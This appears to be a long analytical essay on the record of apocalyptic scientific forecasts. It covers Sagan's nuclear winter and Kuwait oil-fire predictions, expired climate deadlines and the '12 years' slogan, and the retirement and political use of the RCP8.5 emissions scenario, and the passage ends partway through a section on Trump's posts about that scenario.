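Sagan had some support for the result when he announced it, but he expressed more confidence than a one-dimensional model could justify. Almost 100 scientists had discussed the result at a closed-door conference in April 1983, and Sagan reported half a dozen confirming calculations. Rathjens and the physicist Edward Teller, both later critics, were among those he thanked for discussing the essay or reviewing a draft. But the calculation followed a single column of air and ignored winds. Sagan himself wrote that a three-dimensional calculation would be helpful, yet he told readers of *Foreign Affairs* that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions".

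Martin, a sociologist of science, gives the most useful version of the criticism because he applies it to both sides. He argues that choices in the 1983 papers emphasised the worst case. The biologists worked from a "severe" war of 10,000 megatons. They raised human extinction only in their summary and conclusion, without explaining how everyone would die, and did not discuss places such as Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep. The climate paper included a 100-megaton war that caused severe cooling. This scenario involved 1,000 bombs aimed to burn as much city area as possible, but many people took it to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities.

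Martin also repeats a story from Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in the US. In a draft, the climate group used 10,000 megatons as its main case. The group then corrected a twofold error in smoke density and reduced the main case to 5,000 megatons, and the two changes cancelled out. Singer could have cited this as evidence of contrivance, but the reduction may have been innocent, since many earlier studies of nuclear war had assumed 5,000 to 7,000 megatons.

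According to Martin, much of the quarrel was about the burden of proof. The proponents thought they had to show that a catastrophe was possible, while the critics wanted to know what was most likely. This is a fair defence of the biologists, who said they were describing the wars most likely to cause long-term harm. It is a weaker defence of the climate group, who said their main case used the most probable values, so their critics were entitled to judge it as a best estimate.

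Martin notes that the critics had also taken sides in earlier disputes. Singer had disputed warnings that supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer, and John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had long attacked prophecies of environmental doom. Politics may explain why each person looked hard for errors on one side, but none of these critics produced evidence that Sagan expected milder cooling than he announced.

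### From winter to autumn

The most damaging revision came from Schneider and his colleague Starley Thompson, who took the danger seriously and had worked on the problem since the early days. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) presented their milder findings in *Foreign Affairs*, which had also published Sagan's essay. They thought "nuclear autumn" described the likely effects better.

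Santer and Ehrlich (2014), in *Stephen Schneider*, a memoir of their friend, explain what had changed. Schneider's group used three-dimensional models, which could include three things that a column of air over land could not:

- The oceans hold a great deal of heat and lose it slowly, which limits how far the air over nearby land can cool.
- Winds and weather move the smoke about, so its thickness varies with place and height.
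- The season matters. Smoke in July blocks strong sunlight, but in January the northern hemisphere has much less sunlight to lose.

In a 1988 review in *Nature*, Thompson and Schneider estimated that average summer land temperatures across the northern hemisphere would typically fall by 5 to 15 °C, rather than the 25 to 30 °C estimated earlier. The midpoint of the new range is nearly two-thirds lower, a reduction about twice the correction that Sagan had mentioned and set aside. They still thought it plausible that the indirect effects of a nuclear war, including climate disruption, fallout and the collapse of basic services, could threaten more people than the explosions.

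This episode counts in the scientists' favour. Within three years, colleagues with every reason to fear nuclear war published a less frightening estimate in the same publication where policymakers had read the original. Paul Ehrlich, lead author of the biologists' paper that raised the possibility of extinction, later co-wrote the memoir that praised Schneider for the revision.

### The Kuwait oil fires

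Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to its oil wells. On 22 January 1991, as the first wells burned, Sagan appeared on the ABC programme *Nightline*. Discover (1992) quotes him as saying that the effects would be "very similar" to those of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 led to a "year without a summer". He said that crop failure and starvation seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia and perhaps for much of the northern hemisphere.

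He was more careful in print eight days later. In *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), an opinion piece for the *Los Angeles Times*, he wrote that smoke might cover 20% to 40% of the northern hemisphere, and that even smoke over South Asia alone could bring drought and frost. A single freezing night, he wrote, would destroy the rice crop. He admitted that "we cannot be certain" of this, but thought the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people "likely enough" to affect both sides' war plans.

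Turco, who worked on the forecast with Sagan and Crutzen, blamed television for the difference. He told *Discover* that in a soundbite "all the contingencies get dropped out", leaving the scientist stuck with one prediction. But Sagan had about two minutes on *Nightline*, and he said "perhaps" about the wider hemisphere but not about South Asia.

Other scientists disagreed at the time, and not all of them were old opponents. MacCracken, whose own nuclear winter studies had found severe cooling, expected nothing worse than a bad day at the Los Angeles airport, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a 1991 report in *Science*. Some of the reassurance was also wrong. A week before the fires, an expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded* thought Iraq probably could not sabotage all the wells because they were so spread out. Iraqi forces set about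 650 fires, far more than the 363 wells Sagan had assumed.

The Kuwait oil fires did not have the predicted global effects. Hobbs and Radke flew through the smoke in the spring of 1991, when 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day (*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*). Hobbs concluded that the smoke had neither warmed nor cooled the globe, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992). The smoke rose three or four miles, and would have needed to reach seven or eight to cause anything like a nuclear winter. Kuwait itself was sometimes 20 degrees Fahrenheit (11 °C) colder than normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the Asian monsoon still arrived. *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Bakan, 1991) reported a similar pattern in a simulation, with 4 °C of cooling around the Gulf and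 no significant change elsewhere.

The sun's heat did not lift the smoke as high as Sagan's group had expected. According to *Discover*, the soot was about half as dark as forecasters had assumed, and its particles mixed with water instead of repelling it. Herring calculated in *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke from the 1991 Kuwait oil fires* that the sun still heated the plume rapidly, but found that the plume generally stayed below 6 km, where rain could remove it.

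Sagan conceded the error in a later book, *The Demon-Haunted World*. A biography on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap quotes him as writing that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared". He had made a forecast that anyone could check within a year, and he admitted that it had failed. This does not prove that he was sincere, but someone exaggerating on purpose would have had good reason to avoid both making such a forecast and admitting its failure.

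The failure was weaker evidence about nuclear winter than many people assumed. The fires produced less than 1% of the smoke expected from a full nuclear war, and Turco called comparisons with nuclear winter "irrelevant". The *Dallas Morning News* wrote that Sagan had expected the fires to demonstrate the theory, although his opinion piece never mentioned nuclear winter. But the fires did test parts of the theory, and researchers said afterwards that they would have to revise their figures for smoke production and self-lofting.

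### The science since 2007

Later models have not consistently given milder estimates. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews the field for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Studies in the early 1990s put the cooling over land at 10 to 20 °C. In 2007 a group including Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock used a modern climate model to re-examine the effects of a large nuclear war, and found that the whole globe, oceans included, would cool by 7 to 8 °C for years. They also found that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cool the globe by 1.25 °C.

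American weapons laboratories have since reached different results on the smaller war. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model as one of the studies that had predicted severe effects, and found no nuclear winter. The two teams disagreed about how much fuel the cities contained, whether firestorms would form, and therefore how high the smoke would go. Sagan's group faced largely the same uncertainties in 1983. A Livermore team later found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but the cooling ended sooner than in the earlier study.

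Congress asked the US National Academies to examine the effects of nuclear war, and their committee reported in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* describes how the committee split the problem into six linked steps, from how countries would use their weapons to how societies would cope. Because each step is complicated, the committee thought it very hard to predict the results of any particular war with high confidence. Severe cooling after a large war remains a serious possibility, but claims that it would cause human extinction are less well supported. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says that people "carelessly" call nuclear war an existential risk, and considers it a catastrophic one.

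### The cost to credibility

Attacks on Sagan are easy to find, and they have continued for decades. American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) was still using Kuwait as a test of his model 27 years later. In 1992, a journalist in *Discover* wondered whether people would now ignore warnings about global warming. These articles show what their writers thought, but they don't measure how the public responded. Scouras and colleagues left the general public's response for others to study.

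The evidence about scientists and governments is better, but mixed. The publicity worked at first. Congress held hearings and ordered the Department of Defense to report on nuclear winter, then asked it to redo the report. In 1988, two years after Seitz declared the theory dead, Martin judged that its proponents still had more scientific standing than their critics. Scouras and colleagues think the mixing of science and politics gave some officials an excuse to ignore the findings, but they attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War.

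It is also hard to blame the decline in nuclear winter research on Sagan's failed 1991 forecast about the Kuwait oil fires, because the number of major studies had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987.

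## Climate deadlines that have passed

Sagan's forecast about Kuwait failed within months, while people still remembered it. Climate advocates have usually set deadlines years or decades away, and many of those have now passed.

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had passed their dates without the catastrophe occurring. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date, according to Carnegie Mellon University's press release on the study, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Rode singles out two repeat forecasters. Paul Ehrlich had been predicting environmental collapse since 1970 with what Ehrlich called "near certainty". Prince Charles warned repeatedly of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and set a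 new date when the old one passed.

Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half of theirs. Rode and Fischbeck also found fewer search results for the forecasts that mentioned uncertainty. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science, which was roughly Schneider's complaint about television. Fame could explain part of the pattern, though, because Prince Charles attracts more attention than a glaciologist whatever he says, and he is also less likely to hedge.

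The press release emphasizes the finding that the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out". The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put it 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. But more than half of the later forecasts had deadlines shorter than their average. Of the 48 forecasts that had expired by the end of 2020, at most 11 were from before 2000, so at least 37 were later ones, with deadlines no more than about 20 years ahead. Some very distant dates must therefore have pulled the average up.

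### What the 79 forecasts can show

Rode and Fischbeck published their data as *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019). They describe the entries as "apocalyptic" scenarios from "various public figures", which they found through online sources and internet searches. A search turns up the forecasts that people repeat, and critics of climate warnings often repeat the failed ones, so the list is not a random sample. It shows what these forecasts have in common, but not how often people who warn about the climate are wrong. Rode also points out that the list could not have included a successful prediction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

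Fischbeck is too quick to say that all the expired forecasts were wrong, because some deadlines are dates for a last chance to act rather than for an event. A prediction that the sea will flood a city by 2020 is wrong if the city is dry in 2021, but a warning that people must act by 2020 to prevent a flood in 2080 may still be right, and nobody will know for decades. Blair and Balkenende's "10 to 15 years" was a last-chance deadline. So was the one in a 2017 essay in *Nature*, in which seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out that the time was up and asked what came next.

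People who set last-chance deadlines contradict themselves when they renew them. By setting a second deadline after his first had passed, Prince Charles implied that there was still time to act, so the two deadlines could not both have been right.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that expired forecasts damage trust in climate science, but they didn't measure this effect. Rode says that a string of failures "can undermine the public's trust", and Fischbeck compares the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. This is plausible, but people would need to have heard the forecast, remembered its date and blamed scientists for it. The dataset covers only forecasts and search results, so it can't show how many people did.

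### How a UN report became "12 years left"

The best-known climate deadline has not run out yet. In October 2018 the United Nations' climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published its *Special Report* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, the more ambitious of the Paris goals. Two findings in its summary mention 2030:

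- If warming continued at its current rate, it would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052.
- In scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030, and reached net zero around 2050.

Neither finding means that a catastrophe would occur in 2030 or that it could not be prevented after that. The 45% cut also depends on the goal, since the corresponding cut for staying below 2°C was about 25%.

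On the day of the report's release, the *Guardian* ran a story by Jonathan Watts headlined *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). Watts's first sentence was more careful, giving the 12 years as the time left to keep warming to 1.5°C. Other outlets went further. Smithsonian.com wrote of a "12-Year Ultimatum", according to Live Science's *Are We Really Running Out of Time to Stop Climate Change?* (2019), and the *New York Post* wrote "12 years until we're doomed".

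In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic congresswoman, said in an interview that young people felt "the world is going to end in 12 years" without action on climate change, while their elders asked how to pay for it. In March, Beto O'Rourke opened his presidential campaign by claiming that scientists were "absolutely unanimous" that no more than 12 years remained for bold action.

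Ocasio-Cortez probably wasn't exaggerating strategically. A few hours after the interview, she tweeted that the UN "says we've got 12 years left to fix it" and linked to the *Guardian* story (ThinkProgress, *Scientists say Ocasio-Cortez's dire climate warning is spot on*, 2019). She later called the line about the world ending "dry humor + sarcasm", in a tweet that the conservative blog Hot Air (2021) quotes with some scorn. She seems to have sincerely believed a headline and made a grim joke about it, which is consistent with both tweets.

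### The scientists' objections

Many climate scientists disliked the slogan. Kate Marvel of NASA told Axios, in *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), that climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off — it's a slope we slide down". Gavin Schmidt called all such time limits "bullshit", saying that the costs of emissions rise steadily and nothing special happens at any particular temperature. In an Associated Press fact check carried by the Sentinel Colorado (2019), James Skea, a co-chair of the IPCC report, said the panel "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world".

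Myles Allen, the lead author who had explained to governments how close the world was to 1.5°C, gave the fullest account of the mistake. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019), he puts warming so far at just over 1°C and the current rate at a little more than 0.2°C per decade. The remaining half a degree would then take a little over two decades, until around 2040. But warming might already have reached 1.2°C, he adds, and the rate might be 0.25°C per decade. In that case:

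(1.5 − 1.2) / 0.25 = 1.2 decades, or 12 years

One reading of the 12-year slogan treated the early end of a range of dates for reaching 1.5°C as the forecast. Allen writes that even if warming did reach 1.5°C in 2030, it would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers who were striking from school, and he asks what they will think at that point. He also rejects the other reading, that people have 12 years to act. In the scenarios that met the goal, emissions fell to about half by 2030, so the cuts had to start at once.

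Some scientists also defended the slogan. The climatologist Michael Mann told ThinkProgress that every scenario for staying below 2°C involves rapid emissions cuts over the next decade. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, criticised the fact-checkers in *Don't Fact-Check Scientific Judgment Calls*, published in Scientific American. She argued that the IPCC had offered a collective expert judgement, which allows a range of reasonable readings, and that the news organisations now correcting politicians had used the same language of crisis in their own headlines.

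Oreskes is right about some of the politicians, including Senator Elizabeth Warren. The Associated Press faulted Warren for saying that about 11 years remained to cut emissions in half, which is close to what the IPCC had found for limiting warming to 1.5°C. But O'Rourke claimed that scientists were unanimous that this was the final chance, and no reasonable reading of the IPCC's findings supports that.

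### Whether deadlines do more harm than good

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan further back. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Over time, scientists and officials turned "dangerous" into a temperature limit, the limit into a carbon budget (the carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding the limit), and the budget into the number of years left. Two research institutes put countdown clocks on their websites.

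The IPCC's own figures show how little precision such a clock can have. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, one of its estimates of the remaining budget was 580 billion tonnes. People were emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would last:

580 / 42 ≈ 14 years

The estimate of 14 years fell to 10 for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and rose to 18 with another way of measuring global temperature. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could add or subtract 400 billion tonnes from the remaining carbon budget, or nearly ten years of emissions, so a clock that counts down in seconds is absurdly precise.

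Asayama and colleagues think deadlines can also backfire politically. A government under pressure to meet one may look for ways to postpone it, such as letting the temperature exceed the limit for a while and promising to bring it down later. It could also resort to solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. That would stop the warming without cutting emissions, so somebody would still have to remove the carbon dioxide afterwards. Asayama and colleagues also worry that talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian government, that it alienates people who are not already worried, and that the public will become cynical about climate science when the expected disaster doesn't arrive on time.

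Asayama and colleagues argue these points without measuring alienation or cynicism. They are also a little unfair in saying that the IPCC and most climate scientists had kept silent about the slogan, since Skea had publicly rejected it five months earlier. Their criticism applies to the IPCC as an institution more than to the people in it.

The usual reply is that deadlines prompt people to act. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, concede that the 12-year deadline is technically wrong, but write that realistic deadlines "focus the mind and jump-start action". They choose about a decade because cars stay on the road for many years and power plants last much longer, so what people buy and build in the 2020s will affect emissions long afterwards. Lini Wollenberg, a climate researcher at the University of Vermont, told Live Science that a public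 comparison of 4% and 7% annual cuts "would not be an effective message".

Asayama and colleagues themselves credit the "12 years" headlines with sparking calls for radical action, including the school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Nobody knows how much of that would have happened without the headlines. Deadlines can also discourage action. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, worried that 12 years would sound like plenty of time. Daniel Swain of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Inside Climate News, in *What Does '12 Years to Act on Climate Change' (Now 11 Years) Really Mean?* (2019), that the slogan makes anything short of complete victory by 2030 seem pointless, even though less warming is always better than more.

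The argument that deadlines motivate people supports deadlines for goals much better than deadlines for catastrophe. "Halve emissions by 2030 for an even chance of stopping at 1.5°C" is short enough for television and gives people a target. If they miss it, scientists will not have made a false prediction.

### The record of climate models

Climate modellers have made dated forecasts too, and theirs have held up well. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, compared models published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed and found that most had projected about the right amount of warming.

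They ran two tests, because a modeller can misunderstand how the climate responds to greenhouse gases or wrongly guess how much gas people will emit, and the latter is hardly a failure of physics. The first test compared projected and actual warming over time. The second compared projected and actual warming per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other outside influences.

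Suppose, using invented numbers, that a modeller expected forcing to rise by 2 units and temperature by 1°C, but forcing rose by 1.5 units and temperature by 0.75°C. The projected warming was a third too high, but the modeller correctly predicted a response of 0.5°C per unit of forcing. After correcting for differences in forcing, Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 projections they examined agreed with observations. Schmidt was one of the four authors, so modellers were partly evaluating their own field's work, but they published the data and code for anyone to check, as RealClimate (2019) noted.

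On some other questions, scientists' predictions have been too mild. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and give examples from ozone depletion over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest it comes from scientific norms such as restraint, dispassion and moderation. A researcher who wants to look restrained may demand more evidence for a frightening result than for a dull one. The 2018 IPCC report may be an example. While newspapers were presenting it as an ultimatum, Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute told the *Guardian* that it was "incredibly conservative" because it left out climate refugees and the danger of tipping points.

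Climate scientists have underestimated some changes, but the case that they generally do so is weaker. Brysse and colleagues discuss selected examples and acknowledge that scientists have sometimes overestimated. The temperature projections were mostly about right. Pielke (2022), in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, argues that research on the effects of climate change tends to overstate them because it relies heavily on the most extreme emissions scenarios.

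The modellers' good record is compatible with the 48 apocalyptic predictions whose deadlines have passed, mainly because different people made the two sets of forecasts. Modellers projected the Earth's average surface temperature, while princes, politicians, campaigners and some scientists predicted what warming would do to civilisation, which also depends on how people respond. Fischbeck points out that even if sea levels rise as forecast, apocalyptic flooding need not follow, because people can build defences or move.

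This doesn't clear scientists entirely. Of the 79 forecasts, 57% mentioned uncertainty, but fewer than half of the non-scientists' forecasts did, so scientists must have made more than a fifth of the total to raise the average to 57%. One of them was Ehrlich, a biologist who predicted the collapse of societies.

Rode advises anyone who wants the public to believe big predictions to get "little predictions" right first. Climate modellers had been doing that for decades, forecasting warming of a fraction of a degree per decade, with a margin of error. But such forecasts make dull headlines, and the people who saw "12 years until we're doomed" may never have heard of them.

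## The RCP8.5 emissions scenario and its political use

Pielke has spent years criticising the emissions scenario RCP8.5. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers and journalists presented it as the future the world was heading for. In April 2026 an international group of scientists replaced it with a milder scenario, and President Trump then told the public that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong.

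### What the scenario assumes

An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas people might emit over the coming decades, given assumptions about population, economic growth, energy and land use. Climate modellers feed those emissions into their models to estimate how much warming would follow. A scenario can be implausible, but it can't fail as a dated forecast can, because the warming it leads to is conditional on the emissions. Pielke points out in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that the IPCC's 2000 report on scenarios defined one as a "plausible description" of a possible future.

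RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". Scientists published four of them in 2011 so that modelling groups could run the same inputs and compare results. The 8.5 is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, though people sometimes mistake it for a temperature. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that warming under RCP8.5 would reach 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C, according to *Factcheck*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026).

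The designers chose the level of forcing first, and energy modellers then had to work out how the world could get there. They did it mainly with coal. By 2100 annual carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple and coal use grows about fivefold, partly because people turn coal into fuel for their vehicles when oil runs short. In 2011 this looked less odd than it does now. Global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in a decade, and at that rate four more decades would have been enough:

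1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1

Like the Arctic sea-ice forecasts that Schmidt criticised, this calculation only extrapolates a curve. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that energy modellers had relied on estimates of all the coal in the ground, rather than the coal that people could actually dig up, and concluded that futures with so much coal were "exceptionally unlikely". Pielke complained in an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that climate scientists largely ignored the paper. Coal's share of the world's energy had been falling since about 2013.

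### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

The climate researcher Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University led the work on the 2011 pathways. Pielke, in *The Real Costs of Implausible Scenarios*, found that van Vuuren's original paper called RCP8.5 a "very high baseline emission scenario". A baseline is a scenario without climate policy, and baselines vary with assumptions about population, economic growth and fuel prices. RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published baselines. Van Vuuren's paper called RCP6.0 a medium baseline and RCP4.5 a very low one.

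The creators of RCP8.5 also wrote that "no likelihood or preference" attached to any of the pathways. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* quotes the phrase from a 2019 Carbon Brief article.

Other researchers then changed "a baseline" to "the baseline", and then to "business as usual", which most readers take to mean what will happen if people carry on as they are. These small changes in wording made a case near the top of the range look like the expected one. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. According to Pielke, the label even reached land-use decisions in coastal New Zealand. In 2026, van Vuuren said business as usual "was always a wrong way to describe it".

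Modellers don't draw their scenarios at random from possible futures, so a scenario at the 90th percentile of the published range doesn't have a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded. *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp 2026) cites probabilistic projections that give a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, with a median of 5.1. Those projections are newer than RCP8.5 and take account of cheaper clean energy, so they don't show what someone should have believed in 2011. But anyone who still calls RCP8.5 business as usual is presenting an outcome with a 1-in-200 chance as the expected one.

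Climate scientists made this criticism themselves. In 2019 Ritchie and Zeke Hausfather wrote that business as usual now meant about 3°C of warming, rather than 4 or 5°C. The next year Hausfather and Glen Peters, in a comment in *Nature*, asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They added that limiting warming was no less urgent if the alternative was less than 5°C.

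Pielke and Ritchie went further in their 2021 paper, *Distorting the view of our climate future*. According to Pielke, climate researchers had become locked in to scenarios that were "fundamentally flawed and implausible", and the error had spread well beyond climate modelling. Someone who had helped develop the scenarios told Pielke and Ritchie that the RCPs "can start a life of their own".

### Did policy make it implausible?

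Hausfather and Pielke agree that nobody should have called RCP8.5 the expected future. They disagree about whether it was ever a possible one.

Pielke compares the scenario to a calculation about his son, who grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. At that rate he would have been nine feet tall at 28. The boy ate well, saw a doctor and stopped growing at six foot two. Pielke argues that climate policy deserves no more credit for averting RCP8.5 than the boy's diet does for keeping him under nine feet. The scenario required solar power to improve more slowly than it had for decades, so the continued fall in solar prices was a reason to doubt it from the start.

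Chris Smith, a co-author of the paper that replaced RCP8.5, told McSweeney and colleagues that the scenario "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010. Katharine Hayhoe, who had objected to the 12-year slogan, told FactCheck.org for its article *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that emissions had reliably tracked RCP8.5 between 2000 and 2015. That is true, but a match over the first few years is weak evidence that coal use could grow fivefold by 2100.

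Hausfather and colleagues take a position between the two. They concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but think a doubling was. To estimate how much progress the world has made, they compare today's expected warming with the average of the old baselines as well as with RCP8.5:

From RCP8.5: 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C

From the average baseline: 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

They prefer the lower figure, and admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. This seems right. A campaigner who claims that climate policy has already prevented 1.7°C of warming exaggerates its success by comparing it with a future that was never likely. Pielke, however, treats solar power as if it would have become cheap anyway, while Hausfather and colleagues point out that German and Japanese subsidies helped lower its price.

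Pielke also points out, fairly, that the policy-success story is convenient for climate scientists and that van Vuuren is defending his own work. Neither point is evidence of how much coal the world would have burned without climate policy.

### Why scientists still study it

Van Vuuren says RCP8.5 was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk case. Planners often need such cases to prepare for events they don't expect to happen. Kopp mentions flood defences and the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

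He also gives a more technical reason. The US National Climate Assessment, a climate report Congress requires every four years, describes what would happen at particular levels of warming, up to 4°C. Many models reach 4°C by 2100 only if they are run with very high emissions. Without those runs, scientists would have fewer simulations for studying a 4°C world, whatever caused the warming.

The warming expected under very high emissions could also occur under lower emissions. In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, Dessler (2026) ran a simple climate model under intermediate and very high emissions, using 841 different settings for how the climate responds to emissions, all consistent with the warming so far. About 0.5% of the intermediate runs, or roughly four of 841, ended up warmer than the median very-high run, at around 4°C. Dessler calls those temperatures "plausible", so his use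 of the word has to cover some very unlikely outcomes.

Schmidt argued on RealClimate that lower emissions can cause damage similar to that projected under RCP8.5 if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected. Ice sheets may be a better reason for keeping the scenario. According to The New Republic's summary of his argument, they have already melted faster than ice-sheet models predict under RCP8.5. If those models respond too weakly to warming, running them with an exaggerated scenario may give a more realistic amount of melting.

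All this supports running the scenario and reporting the results under a label such as "very high", but not calling them business as usual, and Kopp and Dessler don't claim otherwise.

### The 2026 scenarios

Scientists revise their scenarios for each round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments. In 2017 they replaced RCP8.5 with SSP5-8.5, which kept the same forcing for continuity. Work on the next set began at a meeting in Reading in 2023, and van Vuuren and his co-authors published seven new scenarios on 7 April 2026. They wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing climate policy, recent emissions and the cost of renewables.

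Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the highest of the final scenarios reaches 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of its predecessor. The highest scenarios in the previous three rounds of IPCC reports all reached 4.6 to 4.9°C.

| Scenario | What people do | Estimated warming |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | No climate policy, about five times as much coal | 4.3°C by 2081–2100 |
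| SSP5-8.5 (2017) | No climate policy, same forcing | 4.4°C by 2081–2100 |
| High (2026) | Roll back existing policies, adopt clean energy more slowly | 3.3°C in 2100 |
| Medium (2026) | Keep today's policies | 2.9°C in 2100 |
| Very low (2026) | Cut emissions fast and remove carbon dioxide | About 1.8°C at mid-century, then close to 1.5°C by 2100 |

Van Vuuren compares the narrowing range of emissions scenarios to the range of possible arrival times on a long drive. At the start, a driver has to allow for a traffic jam. Most of the way there, the driver knows whether one happened, so the range of arrival times is narrower. The highest scenario is also lower partly because the new set leaves out worlds without climate policy. Its high case starts from today's policies and assumes they are weakened.

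Pielke doubts that the scientists have solved the underlying problem. In an AEI article on a draft of the scenarios, he complained that they had no formal test for judging plausibility and still favoured the most extreme case they could defend. The scientists acknowledge that their high scenario assumes burning considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves, meaning deposits that companies can extract at current prices. The amount is less than the estimated total in the ground, which new technology or higher prices might make worth extracting.

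The scientists also raised the bottom of the range. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that this was "by far the most important news", because even the most optimistic scenario now overshoots the Paris goal of 1.5°C. He expects 2.5 to 3°C of warming by 2100 on the present course, a level the UN has called catastrophic. Warming could be higher than that. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of 4°C or more in 2100 at about 2% under an earlier version of the medium scenario. Under the final version, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is one in four.

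### From a press briefing to an executive order

Republican officials had attacked the scenario long before its retirement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in 2018 the White House press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, called that year's National Climate Assessment "the most extreme version" and "not based on facts". But the assessment used several scenarios. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a set of plans for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to drop "unrealistic climate scenarios" such as RCP8.5 on the first day.

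In May 2025 Trump issued an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that lists agencies' use of RCP8.5 among examples of the previous government using science "in a highly misleading manner". The order describes the scenario as a worst case that assumes people will burn more coal than they could recover, and adds that scientists have warned against presenting it as likely. Both statements are fair, but the order accuses agencies only of using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is roughly how Hausfather and Peters wanted people to use it.

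Officials soon applied the argument more widely. A draft proposal titled *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment* cited the order as a reason to replace the whole assessment. In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced a report by five researchers and wrote that widely used scenarios had overstated emissions. The government released the report to justify revoking the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. US climate regulation depended on that ruling.

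Pielke thought the report's claims about emissions were accurate, but in an AEI article he gave that section a B-minus for dwelling on RCP8.5. The scenario did not exist in 2009, when the EPA made the endangerment finding, so it could not have misled the officials responsible. The EPA revoked the finding in February 2026, but said it was no longer relying on the report.

### Trump's two posts

On 16 May 2026 Trump wrote on Truth Social that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He accused Democrats of using climate activism to scare Americans and fund "bogus research programs".

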